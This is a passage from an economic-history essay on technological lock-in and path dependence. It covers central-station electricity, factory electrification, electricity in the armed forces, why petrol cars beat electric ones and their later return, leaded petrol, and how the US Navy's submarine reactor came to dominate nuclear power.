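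In *Thomas Edison and the Social Construction of the Early Electricity Industry in America* (1993), the sociologists Patrick McGuire, Mark Granovetter and Michael Schwartz argue that privately owned central stations were only one of several workable arrangements, and not necessarily the most efficient. Morgan and other financiers had favoured selling isolated plants. On the sociologists' account, central stations won because Edison and later Insull could draw on a circle of friends, former employees and investors. Its members sat on one another's boards, ran the trade associations and spread Insull's methods as the proper way to organise a utility.

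The rival explanation is that central stations won because their costs were lower. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, an essay on the history of natural monopoly theory, describes how unit costs fell for several late-nineteenth-century technologies as they operated at larger scale. If electricity was one of them, central stations should have won regardless of who Insull's friends were.

London offers a test because it had the same technology under different politics. In the late 1880s Sebastian Ferranti built a station at Deptford to supply a million lamps, transmitting at 10,000 volts. London's local authorities denied him the market he needed because they preferred to keep their own small stations. British electricity remained more expensive than American until Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid. By the mid-1930s Britain had largely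 caught up with the best American practice. The savings from scale were evidently real, since a public body with no connection to Insull obtained them too, but local politics had delayed them for nearly forty years.

The cost explanation also fits Insull's prices poorly. He adopted a tariff from Brighton, in England, that charged customers partly for their own highest demand, whatever the hour. A bakery whose demand peaked at three in the morning was charged for that peak, even though it added nothing to the generators the utility had to own. John Neufeld argued in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge* (1987) that utilities liked the tariff because it followed what customers would have to spend to generate their own power, since a customer's peak determines the size of the private plant they would need. Utilities could thus offer low prices to customers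 who might generate their own power and charge more to those who could not. Exclusive territories protected this arrangement by keeping out rival utilities.

On balance, cost seems to explain why most businesses stopped making their own electricity. Factories that needed steam anyway often kept their generators, which fits that explanation. Insull's network more plausibly determined who owned the stations, how the states regulated them and how quickly they spread. McGuire and his colleagues are also right that the choice of utility power partly determined costs, because manufacturers concentrated on improving large turbines once utilities were buying them. Nobody knows how much small generators would have improved with the same effort.

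### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes compared electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London in *Networks of Power* (1983) and argued that large systems acquire "technological momentum" as they grow. In this metaphor from physics, a system's mass is its equipment and capital, together with the people and organisations that depend on it. Its goals set its direction, and its speed is its rate of growth. Hughes argued that society can shape a young system fairly easily, while a mature one does more to shape the society around it.

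Hughes's concept of momentum is broader than lock-in because it includes people who actively work to extend a system. Edison's companies ran schools for electricians and wrote manuals that other firms copied. New York's fire insurers published installation rules in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers later agreed on a national electrical code. Each group then had its own reasons to want more of the same kind of electricity supply. The companies built first where customers were most concentrated, so rural areas had to wait for electricity, which later put the electric car at a disadvantage.

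The concept is easier to apply to a system that has already grown than to one that is starting, and Hughes gave no way to measure it. It can also make a system seem more durable than it is. Winskel (1998), in *Privatisation and Technological Change*, found Hughes's approach the most useful for the British electricity industry before its privatisation in 1991. After privatisation, the industry chose a type of gas turbine it had not used before for all its new power stations, and cancelled its plans for new coal and nuclear plants. The engineers and their skills were still there, but new buyers with different preferences were ordering the power stations.

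### Why factories gained late

Factories took decades to benefit from electric power. Around 1900, twenty years after Edison's lamp, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). The motors' share took roughly another two decades to reach half and was about four-fifths by the end of the 1920s.

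A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, and the building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electricity into three stages:

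- **Line shaft drive:** a large electric motor replaced the steam engine, but the long shafts stayed.
- **Group drive:** smaller motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines.
- **Unit drive:** each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The first stage gained little because the factory still worked as before. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole change between 1880 and 1930 and finds that it saved energy but, more importantly, let manufacturers get more output from the same capital and labour. With a motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter, single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes.

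David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that an existing steam factory can make an article for 10. Per article, a new electric factory would cost 7 to run and 5 to build, or 12 in total, while a new steam factory would cost 10 to run and 4 to build, or 14. Anyone building a factory should choose electricity, but the owner of the old one should keep it until it wears out or electricity becomes much cheaper. Electric drive therefore spread fastest in expanding industries. This was a delay rather than lock-in, because each owner could change without waiting for the others.

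But architects and engineers first had to learn how to design the new factories, and for many manufacturers the change was worthwhile only once they could buy cheap power from a utility. So the growth of central stations and the reorganisation of factories helped each other, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model would predict.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories designed around electric power. David had earlier estimated that the growth of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s compared with the decade before. He based this estimate on differences between industries, and those that electrified fastest may have been improving for other reasons. David and Wright also give weight to the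 rise in wages after immigration fell, which gave employers a stronger reason to reorganise.

Nicholas Crafts later compared electricity with steam and computers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002). He found that even before the boom of the late 1990s, computers had contributed at least as much to growth as electricity had over a similar period. His estimates suggest that people who expected more from computers, and later from AI, overestimated how quickly earlier technologies had raised growth.

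### Electricity in the armed forces

Armies and navies also took decades to make full use of electricity. Ding and Dafoe argue in their 2023 article *Engines of power* that a general-purpose technology affects military power through many uses rather than one decisive weapon, that it strengthens armed forces indirectly by making industry more productive, and that most of the benefit arrives late.

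Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns, rather than the electric rays and shock-delivering shells that commentators in the 1880s and 1890s had expected. The dreadnought, a new type of battleship, relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns at long distances. For electricity's indirect effect on military power, Ding and Dafoe point to mass production, which electric factories made easier. The United States built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

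Ding and Dafoe's evidence of delay is mixed. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The example of electric gun firing is much weaker. The British navy introduced it in the early 1870s, well before the 1886 motor that Ding and Dafoe list as the innovation behind it. Their example of late adoption is an American rapid-firing gun of the 1950s, which was a different weapon.

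Ding and Dafoe's main claim is that armed forces need a strong civilian industry to draw on if they are to gain from general-purpose technologies, and that a weaker country cannot quickly acquire one. They are replying to some scholars, including Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who have argued that these technologies spread quickly between countries because private companies develop them, and so narrow military gaps. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but maintaining a separate system became expensive as civilian suppliers moved to alternating current, and the army eventually switched too.

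They test the claim by comparing Britain with Russia. Britain had far more electricity per person and could recruit its electrical engineers for wartime radio intelligence. Russia's armed forces paid for research, trained scientists, subsidised domestic manufacturers and became skilled at electric mines. But Russia imported transformers and measuring instruments, and its industry could not replace them when the war cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow the Russians' orders because the Russians could not encrypt them, and the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

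Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. Ding and Dafoe control for this with submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses, so a weak civilian industry should have mattered less. Russia came closer to Britain in submarines. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had launched the first submarine that could lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, and Russian submarines of the Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917.

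The comparison makes a general Russian resistance to new weapons less plausible, but it is a weaker test of how much the electrical industry mattered. Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote that Russian submarines depended on Germany for their more powerful diesel-electric engines, so the control case had some of the same industrial weakness. A poor country can also concentrate its few specialists on one weapon more easily than it can equip a whole army. Russia's record therefore fits a general shortage of industry and education as well as it fits a shortage of electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case, and a better test would need a country that was rich and industrial but weak in electricity.

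## Cars: why petrol beat electricity, and what nobody planned

While electric motors were taking over American factories, they almost vanished from the road. Few engineers would have predicted this in 1900, when the US Census Bureau first counted motor vehicles. Rhodes (2014), in *Car Wars*, gives the output of the 109 manufacturers in that census:

| Type of car | Number built | Share |
|---|---|---|
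| Steam | 1,681 | 40% |
| Electric | 1,575 | 38% |
| Petrol | 936 | 22% |

Engineers knew steam engines from ships and trains. Electric trams had just transformed city transport, so many people expected electric vehicles without rails to come next. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and the hand crank that started them could injure the driver. David Kirsch, a management scholar, thinks leading engineers then would have predicted that petrol cars would win no more than 2 per cent of the market.

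In September 1902 the trade journal *Motor World* reported that petrol cars already led in output. In 1904 Olds Motor Works built more than 5,000 petrol cars, more than the whole industry's output of electric and steam cars. By 1914 electric cars had lost nearly all their share.

### Why petrol won

The usual explanation, which the historian James Flink supports, is that the petrol car was better because it was faster and could go further from town. According to Rhodes, an electric car travelled 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads and then took many hours to recharge. That was enough for deliveries and short trips, but most early buyers were rich men who wanted to tour the countryside. Petrol was then a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and dealers across the country already sold both.

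Petrol cars later became cheaper and easier to use. Ford launched the Model T at about $850 in 1908 and had cut the price to $600 by 1912. Also in 1912, Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's electric starter, which replaced the hand crank. Both changes made it harder for electric cars to recover, but they came too late to explain why petrol had taken the lead by 1902.

Kirsch gives more weight to business strategy. Around 1900 the Electric Vehicle Company tried to monopolise transport in large American cities with fleets of electric taxis. It planned 12,000 taxis and put about 2,000 into service. Their batteries weighed a ton and needed replacing after each trip. Kirsch thinks the company chose the wrong business model, because it sold rides from a central fleet while petrol firms sold cars to individuals. It defaulted in 1907, and many people blamed the failure on electric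 vehicles in general.

He also thinks that hopes for a better battery hurt the electric car. In 1901 Thomas Edison announced that he was close to a breakthrough, but his battery did not properly reach the market until 1909 and was only a modest improvement. In the meantime, many people who might have bought an electric car waited or bought a petrol one.

The taxi company seems unlikely to have been the main cause, because it defaulted five years after petrol had taken the lead, although its troubles began earlier. Moreover, firms selling electric cars to individuals would have had the same heavy batteries. Another historian, Charles McLaughlin, claimed that steam would have won if Henry Ford had chosen it. Ford's mass production helps to explain the size of petrol's victory, but it also began after petrol was ahead.

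### The missing electricity grid

The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen proposed another explanation in *Nature Energy* in 2021. They collected data on more than 36,000 passenger car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942. They matched each car's specifications with data on the local market, roads, petrol supply and electricity generation, then modelled how carmakers chose which type of car to produce.

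Their results weaken the technical explanation. Electric cars cost more on average, but mainly because manufacturers aimed them at wealthy buyers. After adjusting for performance and other features, Taalbi and Nielsen found that electric and petrol cars cost about the same, according to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a magazine report on the study. The two types also had similar ranges. *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, their article in Scientific American, gives an average electric range of about 90 miles in the 1910s, well above Rhodes's figure. But petrol cars were still more useful on long trips, because drivers could refill the tank in minutes.

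Electric carmakers tended to be in counties that got electricity early and were quickly adding generating capacity. Private utilities found households unprofitable to serve, and in the early 1930s most American homes still had poor electricity or none. By then carmakers had committed to petrol, and they stayed with it as the grid grew.

Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the United States had reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902, 15 or 20 years early. Bakker (2021), in a commentary on the study titled *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, writes that in the 20-year case electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 per cent of the market and carbon dioxide emissions per car might have been 60 per cent lower. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves put the reduction in emissions at up to 75 per cent per mile in 1940. They think the most plausible result was a dual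 system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

These figures assume that carmakers would have responded to a national grid as they did to differences between counties. Counties with early electricity probably also had richer and more urban buyers, which is hard to adjust for completely. No one could have built the 1922 grid in 1902, since Samuel Insull's company adopted large steam turbines only from 1903. The simulation is therefore evidence that the grid mattered, but not that anyone made an avoidable mistake. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the petrol car would be at most second-degree path dependence.

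Evidence from modern Norway supports the general mechanism. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) uses data from 422 municipalities between 2010 and 2017. Part of the analysis compares places that installed their first charging stations with a weighted mix of similar places, to estimate what electric car sales would have been without the stations. The results support building early stations to encourage people to buy electric cars. Norway already had electricity everywhere, so the study tests the effect of charging stations, not of the grid.

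Infrastructure and slow battery charging, which no grid would have fixed, probably explain much of petrol's early advantage. Once petrol led, each new driver made it more attractive to the next, roughly as in Arthur's model. The economist Richard Nelson notes that people who learned to drive in petrol cars tended to buy them, that filling stations opened along the highways, and that oil companies found more oil and cut the cost of refining it. Margolis expects entrepreneurs to overturn such a lead when switching would be profitable, but for most of the twentieth century no available battery was good enough.

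### Who the street was for

Cheap cars soon filled city streets that pedestrians, pushcart vendors and children at play were already using. Probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, describes how the law and public opinion shifted from favoring restrictions on cars to favoring restrictions on pedestrians.

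At first most judges defended pedestrians' right to use the road. In 1906, state speed limits in cities were typically about ten miles an hour. Drivers widely ignored such limits, so some people demanded governors, devices that cap a car's speed. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour.

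Such a cap would have removed much of the car's advantage over horses and trams. Car interests funded a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Norton argues that this scare, more than anything else, convinced the industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already been urging colleagues to persuade the public that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon", as Norton recounts in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*.

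One of their tools was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so the word suggested someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts gave offenders cards explaining the term, and in a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

The carmakers' trade association, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, also offered newspapers a free accident service. Reporters filled in the association's forms, and it sent back statistics with its own conclusions about blame. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who promoted the scheme, said pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and suspected the industry's influence.

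In Los Angeles, a coalition led by Studebaker's top regional salesman hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic ordinance. From January 1925, the ordinance required pedestrians on downtown streets to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules, and at first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them. The ordinance became a model for cities across the country.

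Norton has strong evidence for what the industry wanted, because its leaders stated their aims in speeches and trade journals. How much their campaign changed is harder to know. Norton observes that drivers could force people off the road wherever no police officer was present, and that parents were already teaching their children to look both ways. Fear alone would probably have kept people off many streets. The campaign had a clearer effect on the rules, since the industry defeated the speed cap and made pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way.

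### Suburbs and dependence on driving

Once cars were established on the streets, planners began to design new districts around them. Clarence Stein, one of the architects of Radburn in New Jersey, wrote that motor traffic had made the street grid as obsolete as "a fortified town wall". Radburn had dead-end streets, which kept through traffic away from houses, and separate footpaths.

Many later suburbs copied the dead ends without the footpaths. *Off the Grid... and Back Again?* (2020) compares American neighbourhoods by the decade they were built, adjusting for terrain and the scale of buildings and streets. Neighbourhoods from every decade after 1939 had less grid-like streets than those built before 1940. From the pre-1940 neighbourhoods to those of the 1990s, four-way junctions became steadily rarer, while dead ends, long blocks and car ownership became more common.

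Two houses with adjoining back gardens can be a kilometre apart by road if they are on separate dead-end streets. Shops and bus stops become too far to walk to, so households buy cars, and builders then assume that every household has one. People who already owned cars were also more willing to move to such places, so causation runs in both directions.

Carmakers and motor clubs lobbied for control of the roadway, and Norton cites work by the historian Clay McShane showing that they also wanted cities rebuilt for cars and found early allies among planners. But nobody intended much of what followed. Planners such as Stein wanted streets where children would be safe from traffic, and families wanted a house with a garden. Their choices produced places where people who cannot drive depend on those who can, and where residents cannot easily avoid higher fuel prices. The carmakers who chose petrol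 around 1900 did not consider its effect on the climate either.

### Leaded petrol

The companies behind leaded petrol, by contrast, knew from the start that it was poisonous. Petrol engines of the 1920s tended to "knock", meaning that part of the fuel burned too early. This limited how far engineers could compress the fuel, and so how much power they could get from it. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked under Kettering at General Motors, found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking.

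Midgley and Kettering knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. But a tank of fuel needed much more of it, and anybody could distil it, whereas General Motors could patent the use of lead. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl company to sell the additive. Lead was cheap and effective, and the patent gave the companies another strong reason not to look for alternatives.

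In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Ethyl suspended sales the following year, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For about the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry, above all Robert Kehoe, did most of the research on the additive's health effects.

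Drivers had little reason to pay more for unleaded fuel, because most of the harm from lead fell on other people. Carmakers also designed engines to run on leaded fuel, so a refiner would have lost customers if it had been the only one to drop lead. The change began with the limits on other pollutants that followed the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers met them by fitting catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins a converter, so regulators required most large filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from 1974, and the new cars had a narrow filler neck that a leaded pump's nozzle would not fit.

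This removed the coordination problem, because drivers of new cars could rely on finding unleaded petrol while owners of old cars could still buy leaded. Regulators then tightened the limits on lead in petrol, and a full US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as use of leaded petrol declined. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

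### Why carmakers kept improving petrol engines

Ending the use of lead left the petrol engine in place, and carmakers' research helped to keep it there. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, examined car patents across 80 countries to see what steers that research. They classed patents for electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars as "clean" and those for combustion engines as "dirty". To leave out trivial inventions, they concentrated on those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. Their 2012 working paper counts about 6,500 clean and 18,500 dirty patents of this kind since 1978.

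The researchers estimated the fuel price that mattered to each firm, because a company that sells mostly in Germany has little reason to care about petrol prices in Texas. In Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation*, one of the team gives the formula:

FP(i, t) = Σ ω(i, c) × FP(c, t)

Here FP(i, t) is firm *i*'s fuel price in year *t*, FP(c, t) is the price in country *c*, and ω(i, c) is that country's weight for the firm. The weights are a proxy for the firm's market shares, based on where it had taken out patents before the study period and adjusted for the size of each economy. Suppose a firm has a weight of 0.6 on a country where fuel costs 1.50 and 0.4 on one where it costs 0.80. Its fuel price is 1.22. If the first country raises its price by 10 per cent, the firm's price rises to 1.31, about 7 per cent.

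Higher fuel prices led firms to patent more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Hémous gives an elasticity of about −0.8 for purely dirty patents, so a 10 per cent higher price goes with roughly 8 per cent fewer of them. For patents on making combustion engines more efficient, the elasticity was below 0.3 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Expensive fuel should make efficient engines more valuable, but it also makes buyers more interested in cars without combustion engines.

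Firms that had produced more dirty patents in the past went on to produce more dirty patents, and the same was true of clean patents. Inventions by other firms in the countries where a company's researchers worked had a similar effect. In theory, a firm that is already good at making petrol cars sells a lot of them, so it gains more from cutting their cost. If it sells a million petrol cars and 10,000 electric ones, saving $100 per car is worth $100 million on the petrol cars and $1 million on the electric ones. But an efficient producer has less cost left to cut, which weakens this effect.

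In the model, the first effect dominates if buyers switch readily between cars, or if fuel is a small part of the total cost. Aghion and colleagues checked this with American figures. Ten years of fuel at $4 a gallon came to 64 per cent of the price of an average new car, and the condition held even if buyers switched much less readily than other research suggests.

Some of the persistence may reflect lasting differences between firms, such as the skills of their engineers, and a patented invention may never reach a car on sale. Still, the results help explain why newcomers were prominent in the return of electric cars. Tesla, founded in 2003, had no petrol business to protect, and the Chinese carmaker BYD began by making phone batteries. A rise in fuel taxes can also have a lasting effect, because the clean inventions it encourages make later ones more likely.

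### How electric cars returned

Other industries paid for much of the early improvement in batteries. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and buyers of phones and laptops then funded two decades of development. By the mid-2020s a car's battery pack cost roughly a tenth as much per unit of energy as in 2010. The average price fell another 8 per cent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets.

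China's government had strategic reasons to back electric cars. Foreign companies were far ahead in petrol engines, and the country depended heavily on imported oil. The government subsidised buyers from about 2009 until 2022, waived purchase tax, and from 2019 required carmakers to earn credits for electric models. Some large cities also made it much easier to get number plates for electric cars. In 2025 China produced more than 80 per cent of the world's battery cells (GreenTech Lead, *Global EV Sales to Hit 23 mn in 2026*, 2026).

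Electric cars made up a quarter of all new cars worldwide in 2025, or more than 20 million, and Chinese companies built 60 per cent of them, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). The IEA counts plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, as electric. Battery-only cars were 65 per cent of its total, or about a sixth of all new cars. As late as 2014, a retired Toyota manager told an interviewer that the market for electric cars would stay small.

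Electric cars' share of sales differs greatly by region. InsideEVs' *What EV Slowdown?* gives the IEA's 2025 figures as 53 per cent in China and 28 per cent in Europe. The American share stayed at roughly a tenth that year. Policy still explains much of the change in sales. European sales rose by 30 per cent in 2025 after the European Union tightened its carbon dioxide standards, while American sales fell sharply in the last quarter after buyers lost a $7,500 tax credit.

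In the first quarter of 2026, global electric car sales were 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, following policy changes in China and the United States. They surged in the second quarter as war in the Middle East unsettled fuel prices, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). Electric cars made up 24 per cent of all car sales in the first half of the year, and the IEA expected 29 per cent for the full year.

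The IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from 46 to 53 per cent. Petrol's lock-in has broken in China and is weakening in Europe, but has held so far in the United States. Switching to electric cars doesn't end dependence on driving, because they need the same roads and parking as petrol cars and their owners still live in the same suburbs.

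## Nuclear reactors: a design chosen for submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations now use the type of reactor that the US Navy chose for its submarines. Nuclear power is not a general-purpose technology, because people use the heat from reactors almost entirely to generate electricity and drive ships. But its history shows unusually clearly how a military buyer can determine a civilian design. The armed forces were also early customers for microchips, but the Navy chose its reactor design before a civilian market for reactors existed.

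The economist Robin Cowan told this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) to illustrate Arthur's theory of increasing returns. In Cowan's account, the Navy's early adoption and heavy spending gave the light-water reactor a long head start. By the time its rivals were ready for the civilian market, light water was already firmly established there.

### The designs on offer

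Inside a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they are more likely to split other atoms. Every design also needs a coolant to carry the heat away. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enriched uranium contains a higher proportion of it.

Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant, and they need enriched uranium because ordinary water absorbs some neutrons. A pressurised-water reactor keeps this water liquid under high pressure and uses it to boil a separate supply, while a boiling-water reactor sends its own steam straight to the turbine. Heavy-water reactors use water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs so few neutrons that they can run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors combine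 a graphite moderator with carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant. Sodium-cooled fast reactors use liquid sodium as the coolant and have no moderator, and some of them are breeders, which make more fuel than they use.

### Why the Navy chose water

Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed an engine that would fit in a submarine. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) gives two reasons why Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommended pressurised water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be very compact. Naval engineers also already knew and trusted water systems. Compactness matters much less for a power station on land, which has plenty of room.

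Rickover developed a sodium-cooled reactor at the same time, and at first he preferred it because its pumps were silent and it used heat efficiently. General Electric had begun the project as a civilian breeder reactor. In 1950 the government redirected it to submarines, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening and partly because the civilian version had proved harder than expected.

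To save time, Rickover had each submarine built at the same time as the full-scale prototype of its reactor on land. The water-cooled prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium-cooled prototype leaked because the sodium and the steel were incompatible, and the submarine *Seawolf* developed the same leaks. Repairs were difficult because sodium reacts strongly with water and becomes radioactive in use. The Navy eventually replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a pressurised-water one.

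The choice of light water was much less accidental than the order in which adopters arrive in Arthur's model, because Rickover had tried two designs at full scale and kept the more reliable one. But he was comparing submarine engines, so the result was little help in predicting which reactor would generate the cheapest electricity.

### Shippingport and the fixed-price plants

The first large civilian reactor in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began as a project for an aircraft carrier. After President Eisenhower cut the project's funding, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear technology, turned it into a power station. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, says that adapting a naval reactor was the fastest way to act on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The government also wanted to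 stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain.

Rickover's team had Shippingport running in 1957. According to Touran, its capital cost was about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, so it did little to show that nuclear power could be economical. But it gave engineers experience with valves, pumps and steam generators, and during its development they discovered that uranium oxide, a ceramic, worked surprisingly well as fuel. deLeon (1979), who compares six national programmes in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, calls the American commercial reactor "largely an outgrowth" of the submarine programme.

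Other designs still had a chance. The Commission's five-year plan of 1954 covered five types, including a breeder and a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite moderator. From 1955 the Commission offered to supply fuel and do research for utilities that built demonstration plants, and the utilities proposed a wide range of reactors. Light-water reactors produced the most encouraging results. Ten New England utilities paid the whole capital cost of a pressurised-water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which reached full power in 1961 and cost 23 per cent less than projected.

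Manufacturers then began to subsidise light water themselves. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price that made it look cheaper than coal. The plant used a boiling-water reactor, a type the Navy did not use, but the design drew on much of the same research into fuel and materials. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen fixed-price plants over the next few years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities took the low prices as a sign that the technology was mature. In 1966 and 1967 they ordered about 50 more reactors, nearly all of them light-water, and now the buyers carried most of the risk of cost overruns.

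Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a promising technology to take such early losses. But the government had largely paid for the early development of the designs that General Electric and Westinghouse were promoting. The companies' willingness to take losses shows that they expected light-water reactors to sell, but it isn't evidence that these were the best reactors available.

### The export drive in Europe

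Light-water reactors faced stronger competition abroad. John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate the first years of civilian nuclear power. Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors could be refuelled while running, which suited them to making plutonium for weapons. Military needs had therefore shaped light water's early rivals too, and the design from the American submarine programme prevailed over designs that owed much to other countries' bomb programmes.

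Enriched uranium was another obstacle, because the United States was the main supplier outside the Soviet bloc and a European country that bought an American reactor would also depend on America for its fuel. In 1958 the United States signed an agreement with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, that offered loans and a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium for American-type reactors. Only a few plants resulted, but they gave European utilities experience with light-water reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse also licensed their designs to local manufacturers.

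France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, which its atomic energy agency wanted to keep. The state electricity company preferred light water because it expected lower costs, and the government sided with the company in 1969. France then built more than 50 pressurised-water reactors, at first under licence from Westinghouse. By that point a buyer could also justify choosing light water by pointing to dozens of American utilities that had ordered it.

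### Experience that rivals could not match

Cowan attributes the increasing returns to learning rather than compatibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next reactor by 10 per cent. If the first light-water reactor costs 100, the sixteenth costs about 66. A better rival might cost 90 at first, about 66 by its eighth reactor and about 59 by its sixteenth. But the first utility to order one would have to pay 90 when it could buy a light-water reactor for about 66.

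The evidence that reactors got cheaper with experience is weak. Construction costs rose sharply in the United States during the 1970s, and they also rose in France, even though France built standard designs in series. Later safety requirements account for part of the increase, so experience may have lowered costs while other changes raised them by more.

The evidence of learning is better for reactor operation. A reactor's capacity factor is its output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. According to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), an industry report, the average has risen in each decade since the 1970s and reached 83.7 per cent in 2025. Most of the reactors in that average are light-water reactors. A utility that chose a new design would give up that operating record, a supply of trained operators and a list of known faults.

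From about 1968, Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division, put its resources solely into the sodium-cooled breeder, which was meant to succeed light water. This ended most of the government research that could have helped other designs catch up. Rofer, who worked in a Los Alamos reactor division that closed as a result, considers the decision a serious mistake. The breeder programme never built its planned prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee, as costs rose, prospectors found more uranium and politicians worried about the spread of plutonium.

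### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan reports that engineers considered light water inferior. Arthur made a similar claim for gas-cooled reactors, citing a 1981 article by the physicist Harold Agnew. Agnew had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, but by then he was president of General Atomic, the company that sold gas-cooled reactors in the United States.

The alternatives to light-water reactors have advantages in theory. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter and so turn more of their heat into electricity, and their graphite warms up slowly if the cooling fails. Heavy-water reactors do not need enriched fuel, and fast reactors can get far more energy from the same uranium. Lindberg lists wasteful use of fuel and poor handling of waste among the faults of light-water reactors.

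They did less well in operation. General Atomic's Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado broke down repeatedly and closed in 1989, and the company's customers had already cancelled their orders for larger versions. Both of the early American breeders that Rofer describes had partial meltdowns. France's large breeder, Superphénix, was out of service for much of its short life, although a Russian one has supplied electricity since 1980. Heavy-water reactors have the best record of the three types.

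This does not settle the matter, because Fort St. Vrain was one of a handful of reactors of its kind and had faults that later plants might have avoided. The rivals never received the equal development that Agnew's claim assumes. The ranking also depends on what a buyer wants. A breeder looked necessary when planners expected uranium to run short, but too expensive once more uranium turned up and the fuel was cheap. The safety record is also ambiguous. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both followed a loss of cooling in light-water reactors, and Rofer thinks the safety research that Shaw cut might have prevented them. But the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a graphite moderator.

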